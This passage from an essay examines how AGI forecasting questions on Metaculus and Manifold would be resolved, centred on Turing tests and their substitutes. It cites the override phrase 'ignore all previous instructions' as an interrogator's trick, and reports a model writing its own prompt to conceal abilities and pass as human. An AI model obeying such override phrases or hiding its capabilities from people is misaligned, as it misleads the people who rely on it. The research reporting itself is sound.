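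Closed models also make it harder to determine when a system was first publicly reported, the date that both Metaculus questions take as their answer. Suppose a company announces a proof by an unnamed internal model in May, and the following January releases a model that turns out to meet every condition. If they are the same model, the May announcement might count as the first report, but it might not if it covered only mathematics. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether they are the same model.

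### What outside evaluators can do

Some outside evaluators now have inside access to AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

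This makes it less likely that a company could have a remarkable model for long without any outsider knowing. It could also help with a Turing test, since METR's staff are the sort of people Barnett's definition requires as judges. But the evaluators are there to look for dangers, and they would have to fit the test around that work. If they brought in other judges, the company would have to let those people talk to an unreleased model as well.

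The power to redact and delay matters more for a forecasting question than it might for safety. An evaluator's report could still be useful to regulators with the model's name removed, but a resolver has to know which system passed and that the same system met the other conditions. A delay can also change the answer, because Barnett's question about the long test depends on the publication date.

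### Money and consent

A funder with a modest budget could fix much of this. The table separates what an outside organiser could buy from what only the developer can provide, assuming the model is already commercially available.

| Condition | What money could buy | What only the developer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges, human participants and somebody to run the sessions | Retraining, if the model's refusals or honesty give it away and its weights are not public |
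| Winograd sentences | New, unpublished sentences | Nothing |
| MMLU and APPS | The cost of running the questions | Nothing |
| SAT mathematics | A recent exam and somebody to mark it | The number of SAT exams in the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | The experiment and somebody to count the hours | A record of any play during earlier training |
| Model car | A kit, a robot and engineers to connect it | Possibly further training to control the robot |

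If the model is not on sale, every row needs the developer's consent.

A patron who wanted an answer would probably do better to pay judges than to offer a prize. Loebner's $100,000 prize drew hobbyists and small firms for almost thirty years, but large companies never entered, and they need the money far less now. With judges hired, the patron could pick a model that anyone can use and run the test without waiting for its developer to enter.

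## When other evidence can stand in for the test

Until someone pays judges to conduct the required test, anyone who thinks a system already meets the criteria has to argue from tests that other people ran for other reasons. Substitute evidence is a result from a test other than the one the question names, offered to show that the system meets the criteria. For example, if a question requires a two-hour interrogation, a result from five-minute chats is substitute evidence.

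Both Metaculus questions accept some substitutes for the tests they name. The weak question asks for a Turing test "of the type" that would win the Loebner silver medal, and its Winograd condition allows a "comparable data set" on which people score at least 90%. The general question accepts a test that is "sufficiently similar" to the two-hour Turing test. The Winograd wording gives a way to check comparability, since anyone can measure how people score on a new set of sentences, but the two Turing conditions don't specify which similarities matter.

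### The functional-equivalent rule

Metaculus administrators also try, by default, to replace any source they judge to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate" with a functional equivalent. A question's author can override this default by writing, for example, that "the question will resolve Ambiguously" if the source is no longer available. Neither AGI question contains such an override.

Whether a replacement makes sense depends on why the question's author named the source. Metaculus gives the example of a question about American COVID-19 deaths according to the Centers for Disease Control. The forecaster cares about the deaths, and the agency's count is a good enough approximation, so another reliable count would do. A question about the Electoral College's votes allows no replacement because only the Electoral College can cast them. The same was true of the Metaculus question about the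 Loebner silver medal, which only the Loebner Prize could award. The weak AGI question uses the medal only as a standard of difficulty, so another contest could replace the Loebner Prize.

The rule is still hard to apply to a Turing test. Administrators can switch from one health agency's figures to another's because both agencies have counted the same deaths. If the Loebner contest is no longer held and nobody else has tested the model, there is no other result to use. The rule supports accepting a different contest of the same difficulty, but only if someone has held one.

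### How to judge whether two tests are equivalent

For a forecasting question, two tests are equivalent if a system that passes one would also pass the other. One way to judge this without running both is to list what makes the named test hard and compare the substitute on each feature:

- **Length.** With more time, judges can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.
- **Expertise.** Judges who know how AI systems fail can aim at those failures.
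- **Adversarial instructions.** Judges who are trying to unmask a machine ask different questions from people who are making conversation.
- **Media.** A participant who can receive images and audio files has more ways to give itself away.
- **Pass mark.** Fooling half the judges is harder than fooling a third of them.
- **Repetition.** A system that passes once may have been lucky.

A pass on a substitute test counts as a pass on the required test if the substitute is at least as demanding on every feature. Being stricter on one feature doesn't make up for being easier on another, because three hours with judges who don't know what to ask may be less searching than one hour with judges who do. If the substitute is easier on any feature, anyone relying on a pass needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter much. A system that fails an easier substitute would presumably fail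 the required test too, but failing a harder substitute doesn't show whether it would.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The result people cite most often comes from two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) described two studies with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a third study with a 15-minute limit.

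In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to hold two text chats at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, both trying to seem human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and when time ran out the interrogator had to choose which was the person. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an AI passes if interrogators can't identify the person more often than that. This three-party design is harder for the AI than a chat with a single partner, because the interrogator can compare it with a human.

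The participants in the five-minute studies were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave background such as the rules and recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. They had picked this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a simple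 chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI as the human.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
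| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people it competed against. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't all guessing. But with only the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

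The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them did either. A trader on Manifold who had tried the test online pointed out that nobody should choose the AI more than half the time, since an interrogator who couldn't tell which was the AI could toss a coin.

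The 15-minute study had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. Interrogators had to use the full time, and the median conversation was 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. GPT-5 passed, as did Meta's LLaMa, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had. Because the model had changed, that comparison can't show whether the extra time helped the interrogators.

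LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested at both lengths with the same kind of prompt and participants from the same site. Interrogators chose it in 90 of 139 five-minute games (65%) and 84 of 151 fifteen-minute games (56%). A difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in nine, so it is weak evidence that longer conversations are harder for a model. Two hours is eight times as long as the fifteen-minute games.

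### Tests without a time limit

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit. It reports 37 games in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, and 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman, which was Turing's original comparison. The machine would pass if interrogators were wrong about it as often as they were about the man. Only one of the 37 interrogators misidentified the machine. Games in both versions lasted more than five minutes on average, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that models may have succeeded in other studies because the time limits were short. That is reasonable, but the model's age could explain the result equally well. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests of older models also identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

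The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* also had no time limit, and its model, ChatGPT 5.2, was much newer. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, partly because there is less Finnish than English in its training data.

This appears to be the closest anyone has come to the two-hour test in length, but each judge asked only about five questions while also answering another judge's questions. The 15-minute American games contained far more conversation. The sample was also so small that the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about two-thirds, and the model was helped by instructions that included the approximate length of the human's answer.

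The judges' methods offer some evidence about whether expertise helps. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only two. They did better with questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant. Similarly, the tricks that worked best in the American study are ones that an AI researcher would try early on. However, Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. But these people rated their own knowledge in an exit survey, which is much weaker evidence of expertise than a job studying how these systems fail.

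In a harder variant, the machine has to pass as a particular person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it chat with 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues for up to ten minutes. These judges picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, but with so few rounds, that result can't be distinguished from guessing. The organisers also set a topic for each conversation, to stop people asking things like what they had given each other for their birthdays. A two-hour test is meant to allow such probing questions, so this test isn't stricter overall, even though imitating a particular person is harder.

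Models also do best in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, people correctly told humans from machines about 73% of the time. The general question lets participants exchange audio files, so a judge could ask a participant for a recording of themselves humming a tune. 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a video test by the American company Tavus in which 26 of 54 people took its new model for a real person during a one-minute call.

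### The tests side by side

The first three rows give the tests that forecasting questions refer to, and the others are the main text-based tests that researchers have run.

| Test | Time | Judges and their instructions | Media | Pass mark | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner finals, 2018 | 25 minutes with a program and a human | Not specialists; had to unmask the program | Text | Fool at least half the judges | Four judges; the weak question adds "reliably" |
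| Two-hour test in the general question | 2 hours | No expertise specified; told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine | Text, images, audio files | Not specified | One pass is enough |
| Barnett's 2022 test | At least 2 hours | AI experts, trying in good faith to unmask it | Any that allow natural language | Half the judges rate it above 20% of the humans | One pass is enough |
| Jones and Bergen, short version | 5 minutes | Students and paid volunteers; had to pick the human | Text | Judges do no better than chance | 254 games for GPT-4.5 with the persona |
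| Jones and Bergen, long version | 15 minutes | Paid volunteers; had to pick the human | Text | Judges do no better than chance | 150 games for GPT-5 |
| *Cultural Competence in Context* | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Volunteers; had to pick the human | Text | Judges do no better than chance | 36 games |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | University volunteers, excluding computer science and philosophy | Text | Judges are wrong as often as about a man posing as a woman | 37 games |

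None of the completed tests is close to Barnett's 2022 version. The persona that worked so well on students would probably hurt a model's chances there, because a slangy teenager who doesn't know much would stand out among human participants who are all AI experts. A model would need a persona that can discuss the field convincingly with specialists for two hours. The completed tests also don't match the one in the general question, which is longer and allows more media. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

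### Whether the results are enough for the weak question

The weak question is a closer call. The case for accepting the 15-minute study is that it used essentially the Loebner format, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with one human and one machine and then must choose between them. Its judges had 15 minutes instead of 25 but, like the Loebner judges, they weren't specialists. Its 150 games are also much better evidence of reliability than the four that decided a Loebner final.

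The pass mark of two judges out of four is also easier to reach than it sounds. If GPT-5 kept its 59% win rate with the Loebner judges, it would pass about 81% of the time, while a perfect imitation of an average human would pass only 69% of the time. Better judges with ten more minutes would presumably lower GPT-5's win rate, but even at 39% it would have about a one-in-two chance of a medal.

However, "reliably" means more than an even chance, and nobody knows how far GPT-5's win rate would fall. The Loebner judges had agreed to spend a day catching machines, and most could do it within a few questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose ELIZA as the human in about one game in six even when they had 15 minutes, which suggests that some weren't trying hard or had odd ideas about what an AI would sound like. One Loebner judge recalled a stricter threshold, under which a machine had to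 fool three judges out of four. GPT-5's chance of meeting it would be about 46% even if its win rate didn't fall.

Manifold traders similarly disagreed about the five-minute result. One called it strong evidence that AI could already pass a full test or would very soon, while another put it at the opposite end of the spectrum from the "high-quality" test in the market's title.

The evidence probably favours the view that a leading model with a good prompt could win a Loebner silver medal today. The models in these experiments are already old, and the 15-minute result leaves some margin for tougher judges. But this is a forecast of how a contest would go, and a resolver might reasonably want one to be held. Accepting this evidence in place of the test would also settle only one of the four conditions, and the same system must meet the other three. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, which had the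 most impressive score, so nobody outside the company can now check whether it does.

### The argument from greater achievements

Substitute evidence can also come from outside Turing tests. The argument is that a system that has done something far harder than anything on the list could surely do everything on it.

For example, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A system capable of this could almost certainly score 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT.

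The inference is most convincing there because the harder task uses the skills that the easier one tests, but it is also least needed for those conditions. It is less secure for the other exams. A result in geometry is no evidence of competence in law or medicine, which the Hendrycks questions also cover. The APPS condition allows one answer per problem, whereas a search for a proof can succeed after a thousand failed attempts. These gaps hardly matter for a commercial model, since anyone can run the exams on it.

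No achievement, however great, can show that a system kept to the limits on how many SAT exams were in its training data or how many hours it played *Montezuma's Revenge*. A mathematical result also isn't evidence that the system can assemble a model car.

The argument is weakest for the Turing test, the condition for which people most want a substitute. Passing as human partly means hiding what you can do. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a participant to be human because the participant didn't know something. Temtsin and colleagues point out that in an earlier two-party experiment, the prompt that helped GPT-4 pass included the line "You're pretty bad at math". A model that answered a judge's hardest mathematics question with a correct proof would probably be identified as a machine immediately.

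An AI system's skill at imitating people also seems largely independent of its other abilities. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino et al., 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and guessing where someone would look in an image. Human and AI judges then made 72,191 attempts to tell which responses came from people. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera et al., 2022), reported that a system's skill at imitation barely correlated with its results on conventional measures of AI performance. If that holds for the leading models too, a higher score on a mathematics benchmark is almost no reason to expect a better result in a Turing test.

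A more careful version of the argument is that a sufficiently capable system could work out for itself what to hide. Bergen was sceptical of this in 2026, saying in UC San Diego's announcement of the journal article that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to figure out what that would take. The Finnish experiment suggests that they have since improved. The researchers described the test to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It wrote instructions to seem like a credible ordinary person instead of an intelligent or helpful one, to forget details now and then, and to avoid understanding things too quickly. The researchers still had to ask for the prompt, but the model worked out which abilities to conceal.

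One reader went further in a comment under *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, writing that if AI could fully automate AI research, it would soon be able to produce a system that could win the medal. That may well be right, but automating AI research would then be evidence that someone could build such a system, not that one already exists.

People who want to allow this kind of inference can write it into their terms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the terms of a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Under those terms, a task can count as achieved even if no system has attempted it, provided the judges decide that it was technically feasible at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The Metaculus questions have no similar provision apart from their clauses on developers' statements and votes.

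### The claim that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, *Nature* published an article arguing that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Its opening, reproduced in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), describes Turing's question as whether machines could have enough flexible, general competence to pass as human "to unaware humans". The article says the answer now appears to be yes, then immediately cites a language model's result from March 2025, the month of Jones and Bergen's preprint.

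The word "unaware" makes the article's standard much easier to meet than the one in the forecasting questions, because people who don't suspect a machine have no reason to probe for one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was an AI, so their result is stronger than the article's description requires. But the forecasting questions call for experts with two hours, and these interrogators had far less expertise and time.

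Others reject the evidence that AI has passed the Turing test, or reject the test as a measure of AI. In their August 2026 revision, Temtsin and colleagues call claims that language models have passed it premature, though they tested only one model, an old one. The *Science* article that CHIA announced the same month rejects imitating, matching or replacing people as the measure of AI.

*Nature*'s claim and the Metaculus questions are about different things, which matters more to a forecaster. Someone could accept the whole article and still hold that neither question has an answer yet, because no argument about intelligence in general shows that a particular system can explore 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after 100 hours of play. The article could still influence a resolution if it persuaded the people with authority over the question.

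## Who decides, and how much freedom they have

Only an administrator can resolve a forecasting question on Metaculus. Elsewhere the decision belongs to a market's creator, a company employee, token holders, who vote, or an acquaintance who has agreed to judge a bet. When nobody has run a required test, these people have more to decide than usual, and some have much more freedom than others.

### Metaculus administrators

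Besides entering a date or a Yes, administrators judge whether a source is defunct and what could replace it. For Barnett's questions, they also judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Users elect volunteer moderators, who help mediate disputes but can't resolve questions. A forecaster who thinks an answer is overdue can tag the administrators in a comment, though Metaculus asks people to do this at most once a week per question.

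Scheduled dates don't bind the administrators. They settled the question about the Loebner silver medal on 27 October 2021, although Metaculus listed March 2025 as its closing date. They can also reverse a resolution that was wrong "given the information available at the time". That would cover a mistake such as overlooking that a test lasted one hour instead of two. It's less clear whether it would cover a resolution based on a test that everyone accepted but that was later exposed as rigged.

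The weak AGI question's administrators have already had to interpret the phrase "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". They read it as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", rather than by judges who know little or nothing about the field. Their evidence was that old Loebner transcripts included Winograd sentences, which a naive judge would be unlikely to think of. On this reading, Jones and Bergen's 15-minute study probably isn't enough, because its interrogators were paid volunteers who needed no expertise. The reading is arguably stricter than the contest itself, whose judges once included a television presenter. It also doesn't appear in the criteria that Our World in Data copied in March 2023, so a forecaster who read only the criteria could easily have missed it.

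### The fifteen-minute guideline

Metaculus rejects proposed questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough to justify the work. This rule covers only the acceptance of new questions, so an administrator could spend a week on an old one, and questions with 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters would presumably count as important. Still, the rule suggests that Metaculus normally expects administrators to do little more than look up a figure or read a few news reports.

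A dispute over a Turing test would take far longer to settle. If ten judges each spent two hours with an AI, there would be 20 hours of conversation to read, not counting the human participants' side. An administrator would also have to find out who the judges were, whether they had really tried, whether the organisers had left out any failed attempts, and whether the model was the same one that met the other conditions.

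An administrator would probably rely on somebody else's account, such as a paper, a developer's statement or an expert vote. If a forecaster links to a paper reporting a two-hour adversarial test, the administrator can check it in perhaps 15 minutes. Evaluating an argument from a dozen partial results that some model could pass such a test would be a research project. Until somebody holds the test, forecasters can offer only that kind of argument, so the administrator will most likely leave the question open.

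### Authors' votes and resolution councils

In both bundle questions, the author and two experts he picks can settle the hard judgement by vote, so he can be outvoted only if both experts disagree with him. The weak question's text doesn't cover what happens if he is unavailable or unwilling, and it doesn't bar the voters from having their own forecasts on the question.

The site's current guidelines rule out such votes, but they are advice to people writing new questions. Metaculus also promises to follow the written criteria whenever possible, and those criteria include the vote. An administrator would therefore most likely enter the panel's decision. For the weak question, though, someone must first agree that there is a "contention" for the panel to settle, and the administrators seem to make that decision.

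Today Metaculus would probably use a resolution council for a question like this. A council is a person or group, identified in the resolution criteria, with the authority to choose the answer that best fits the question. Metaculus reserves councils for questions that could be among the top 1% on the site in impact. It can replace a member who is unavailable, which fixes one weakness of the authors' votes. A council also doesn't have to wait for a dispute, and its members can spend longer than 15 minutes on the evidence.

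Appointing a council settles who decides, but its members still need a view on whether an untested system can qualify. Suppose all three members agree that a model would very probably pass two hours of expert questioning. One might vote to resolve the forecasting question, while another might want to wait until someone runs the test. Forecasters then have to predict how the members will treat missing tests as well as how AI will progress.

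### Market creators and their moderators

The creator of a Manifold market has more freedom than a Metaculus administrator because Manifold doesn't ask creators to follow a question's text as strictly. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader complained that no developer would remove SAT questions from its training data "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Another user replied that, according to the creator, expert consensus would decide the market, not the strict criteria. A model could therefore count as weak AGI on one site but not on the other, even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

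If a creator disappears on Manifold, moderators can step in, and the procedure depends on how clear the answer is. If it's obvious, they can resolve an inactive creator's market immediately, and an active creator's market a day after a reminder. (A creator is active if they have bet, commented or made a market within the past two weeks.) If the criteria seem to have been met but people disagree about how to read them, moderators should first try to get the creator to decide, even if that means waiting a couple of months. If that fails, three moderators can resolve the market if they all agree. Otherwise, they resolve it as N/A, which cancels the market and returns everyone's mana.

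Moderators have much less room to overrule a creator who is still around. They can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they can only comment on one that is defensible, "even if poorly". Under this rule, they probably couldn't overrule a creator who declared in 2027 that an untested model could pass a Turing test, or one who refused to declare it.

Some creators write fallback rules into their questions. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, which concerns the Kurzweil–Kapor test, allows an equivalent test if the organisation hosting the bet no longer exists, and resolution by moderator consensus or as N/A if the result is ambiguous. These rules cover the loss of the organisation fairly well, but leave open how moderators should resolve the question if the organisation survives and never holds the test.

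Among real-money markets, Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide whether events meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket lets owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake it to vote on the answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit cryptocurrency, so a voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. This is probably fine when the answer is widely reported, but it gives voters little reason to spend a week reading Turing test transcripts.

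### An arbiter who arrives late

Two people making a private bet can choose any judge they like, and they often don't pick one until they need one. In 2016 Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that served cultured meat, at first for free. As the deadline approached, it was unclear whether the kitchen counted as a restaurant and whether it was selling anything. It was also unclear whether the sales had to be going on at the end of 2021 or whether any earlier period would do.

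An arbiter ended up deciding, and had to define the terms further before applying them. Even after ruling, the arbiter wasn't certain the ruling was right.

The facts in that case were fairly easy to find out, and only the wording caused trouble. In a bet on an untested AI system, the arbiter would have to settle the wording and also estimate what the system could do. Choosing the arbiter late makes the problem worse, because by then each side knows which interpretation would win it the bet and can guess which candidates share that interpretation. That may not matter much when the stakes are small and the two people trust each other, as in that case.

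### Following the text

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract on grounds of fairness. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, whichever interpretation the administrators choose. The forecast also becomes less useful to everyone else, because it averages answers to two different questions. Administrators therefore keep as close as they can to a reasonable interpretation of the written words, and if events don't fit those words, they may close the question without scoring anyone.

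This argument has some force for the AGI questions. A forecaster might believe that AI will be extremely capable by 2027 but expect the weak question to resolve in 2035, because they don't expect anyone to stage the Turing test or vouch for the result. They have read the criteria and thought about each way the question could resolve. If an administrator waived the test in 2027 because the answer had become obvious, this forecaster would lose points to people who had read only the title.

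But strict reading can produce results that almost nobody wanted. The betting exchange Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. North Korea did launch a missile, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined for security reasons to comment on whether the missile had left North Korean airspace. Tradesports therefore settled the contract as if no launch had happened. Its spokesman pointed out that traders were supposed to know the rules before betting. That is true, but because the settlement depended on what the Pentagon would confirm publicly, the price was not a reliable guide to whether North Korea would launch a missile.

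### Following the purpose

David Manheim, who writes about forecasting, uses an analogy from accounting in *Systematizing Epistemics* to argue for relying on a question's purpose. American accounting relies on detailed rules for every situation, but clever accountants keep finding ways around them, so new rules constantly have to be added. International accounting leans more on a few principles, such as good faith and an accurate picture of the company's finances, and trusts accountants to apply them. Question writers can similarly try to foresee every case, or state what they're trying to find out and leave the details until they come up.

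Manheim thinks rules are useful when you don't trust the people making the decision, and that they make the decision easier to predict. Forecasters tend to like rules for these reasons, but the people who read forecasts want the answer to match what the question was meant to be about. A question about COVID-19 cases in early 2020, for example, could turn into a forecast of how quickly governments would roll out tests.

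He also gives an example from Congress. A question about whether a particular gun bill will pass the Senate with 51 votes is very clear, but it gives the wrong answer if Congress folds the measure into another bill. Asking whether "a bill such as" that one will become law is vaguer, but the hard cases are at least ones that somebody cares about.

One reader replied that an adaptive approach is hard to run with more than a small group of like-minded people. This reader would rather accept some technically correct but silly answers than not know how a question will resolve, and had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a market on the US election. Manheim conceded much of this, saying that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous but shouldn't change the answer when it is clear. The reader responded that people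 disagree about what is clear, citing a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to them and to its author, but not to another forecaster.

Given that concession, Manheim and Metaculus would both follow clear text. When the text is unclear, Manheim would choose the reading that fits the question's purpose, while Metaculus is more willing to leave the question unscored.

The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data is clear, so a model trained on hundreds of them fails the condition on either approach, however good it is at mathematics. The phrase about the Loebner medal is unclear, so the question's purpose can help, and the administrators' requirement of informed judges looks like a sensible guess at what the author wanted. "Tested" is also unclear, and the purpose favours the looser reading, that serious testing of any kind is enough. Aguirre introduces the weak question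 as a way to narrow the enormous spread of expert opinion on when general AI will arrive, and whether a chatbot contest is held has no bearing on that.

Purpose is less helpful for resolving a bundle question as a whole, because people can describe its purpose in several ways. If the aim is to establish when AI reaches human-level reasoning, a system that proves famous theorems but has never played *Montezuma's Revenge* might deserve a Yes. If the aim is to establish when a system can do a range of things an ordinary graduate finds easy, playing the video game is part of that range. The question's text mentions both aims. A resolver who set the text aside would have to pick one, and forecasters couldn't have known which.

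The approach works better in a small group that isn't scoring its forecasts. Samotsvety (2023), a team of experienced forecasters, used a Turing test to define AGI and told its members to read the definition "in spirit" and not "as is", to avoid "annoying edge cases". It acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. This is a reasonable instruction for a survey of opinions. But one member put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 39% and another at 28%, and some of that difference could come from interpreting the definition differently.

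### Edits to questions that are still open

An old question can be reworded if its wording causes trouble, but people have already made forecasts under the earlier wording. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens and says it typically notes them in the question's text and comments. Its administrators weigh fairness to existing forecasters. They are most willing to clarify a question if it is new, if its criteria conflict, or if they can add detail without changing the meaning much.

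At least two changes to the AGI questions don't fit that description well. In March 2023, the weak question still had its limit on SAT exams in the training data, but copies from early 2026 omit it. This change removed a condition rather than clarifying it, and it came after the question had been open for more than three years. There was a good reason to remove the limit, since outsiders can't check the training data of a closed model. If the live question also omits it, one of the obstacles that only a developer could clear is gone.

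The general question no longer requires a minimum of 75% in every Hendrycks subject. The copy on Manifold still includes that minimum, but the text that Longterm Wiki captured in March 2026 does not. A comment on another Manifold market, apparently from the spring of 2025, lists it among the Metaculus criteria. If the commenter was reading the live page, somebody removed the minimum during the following year or so.

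None of these copies records who made either change or why. Both changes make the questions easier to satisfy, so forecasters who noticed them should have moved their dates earlier, but those who had stopped visiting the site wouldn't have noticed. Movement in the two medians over several years may therefore partly reflect the changes to the questions, not just changing expectations of AI.

The title of Anthony's weak question has also changed. The web address still refers to "the first artificial general intelligence system", but the title now refers to a "weakly general AI system". The change makes little difference to someone who follows the text, because the list of conditions decides the answer. It could matter a great deal to someone who follows the purpose, since a system that is clearly weakly general might fall well short of AGI.

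### The markets whose creator left

Manifold's moderators faced most of these problems at once with about two dozen markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, from 2025 to 2048. A user called RemNi had created them all with the same description of AGI, as a system that could learn and solve problems in many different areas, "much like a human being", and had specified no tests. RemNi told traders that no existing set of criteria seemed quite right and planned to stay close to the general consensus or write a list later, but then deleted the account.

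In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator called dreev asked traders whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the site's market on a high-quality Turing test. Many objected. One had bet on No because they didn't think a Turing test was a good criterion. Another argued that the first AGIs would come from laboratories trying to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test that relies on deception would give an answer a year or two late. A trader also disagreed when the moderator described passing a long, adversarial Turing test as the one requirement everybody accepted.

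The alternative was the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person working from home. Some traders thought this was also too weak, because the original description required learning quickly from experience, and a system might do such a job without that ability. One asked why criteria that were already clear needed to change. The moderator answered that they only wanted to clarify phrases such as "learns quickly". Some people also opposed cancelling the markets, because traders could lose profits they had made years earlier.

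The moderator had also bet heavily against AGI arriving in the next few years, and said so. The remote-worker definition would favour those bets because it would be harder to satisfy, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test to avoid looking biased. The moderator deserves credit for disclosing the bets, but choosing a definition to avoid looking biased still lets them affect the decision.

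The search ended on 2 November 2025, when another moderator, Stralor, added a note to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* and *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. Both now use a different Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, as their baseline. If the baseline resolves No for a market's year and every earlier year, that market automatically resolves No. If the baseline resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", which reopens the argument about what AGI means.

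Dreev created the baseline market and bets in it. In the description, dreev calls the definition of AGI a work in progress and tells people, in capitals, not to trade yet. Dreev leans towards the remote-worker idea and treats passing a Turing test as neither necessary nor sufficient. One trader withdrew because any set of criteria would need judgement calls, and another thought a creator shouldn't bet on something so subjective. Dreev replied that trust in the creator matters more than whether the creator has a stake, and promised to explain the reasoning, listen to objections and hand the final decision to somebody else if dreev judged it necessary.

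The dates also don't match, since the baseline's last option appears to be "2035+" and RemNi's series runs to 2048. The arrangement is workable for the nearer years. Before the note, traders put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at about 1%, so the choice of definition hardly mattered for that market. It matters more for the market on AGI before 2028, which stood at 15% some time after the note.

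A commenter on the baseline market asked what would happen if an existing model could meet the criteria with some extra training but nobody attempted a suitable test that year. Dreev was inclined to say that the model wouldn't count until it met the explicit criteria. If that view holds, an untested model would leave the baseline market at No, and RemNi's markets would follow it.

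## Ambiguous, annulled, resolved No or left open

If a year ends with no suitable test, dreev's baseline market will probably resolve to No for that year. When a Metaculus question lacks a test result, an administrator can enter No, or a date beyond the end of the range if the question asks "when". They can also close the question as Ambiguous or Annulled, or leave it open.

Resolving the question as No rewards the forecasters who doubted that the event would happen. Resolving it as Ambiguous or Annulled ends forecasting and gives nobody a score. Leaving it open postpones the final scores, and the question keeps producing a forecast date that people can quote.

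### Which label fits a missing test

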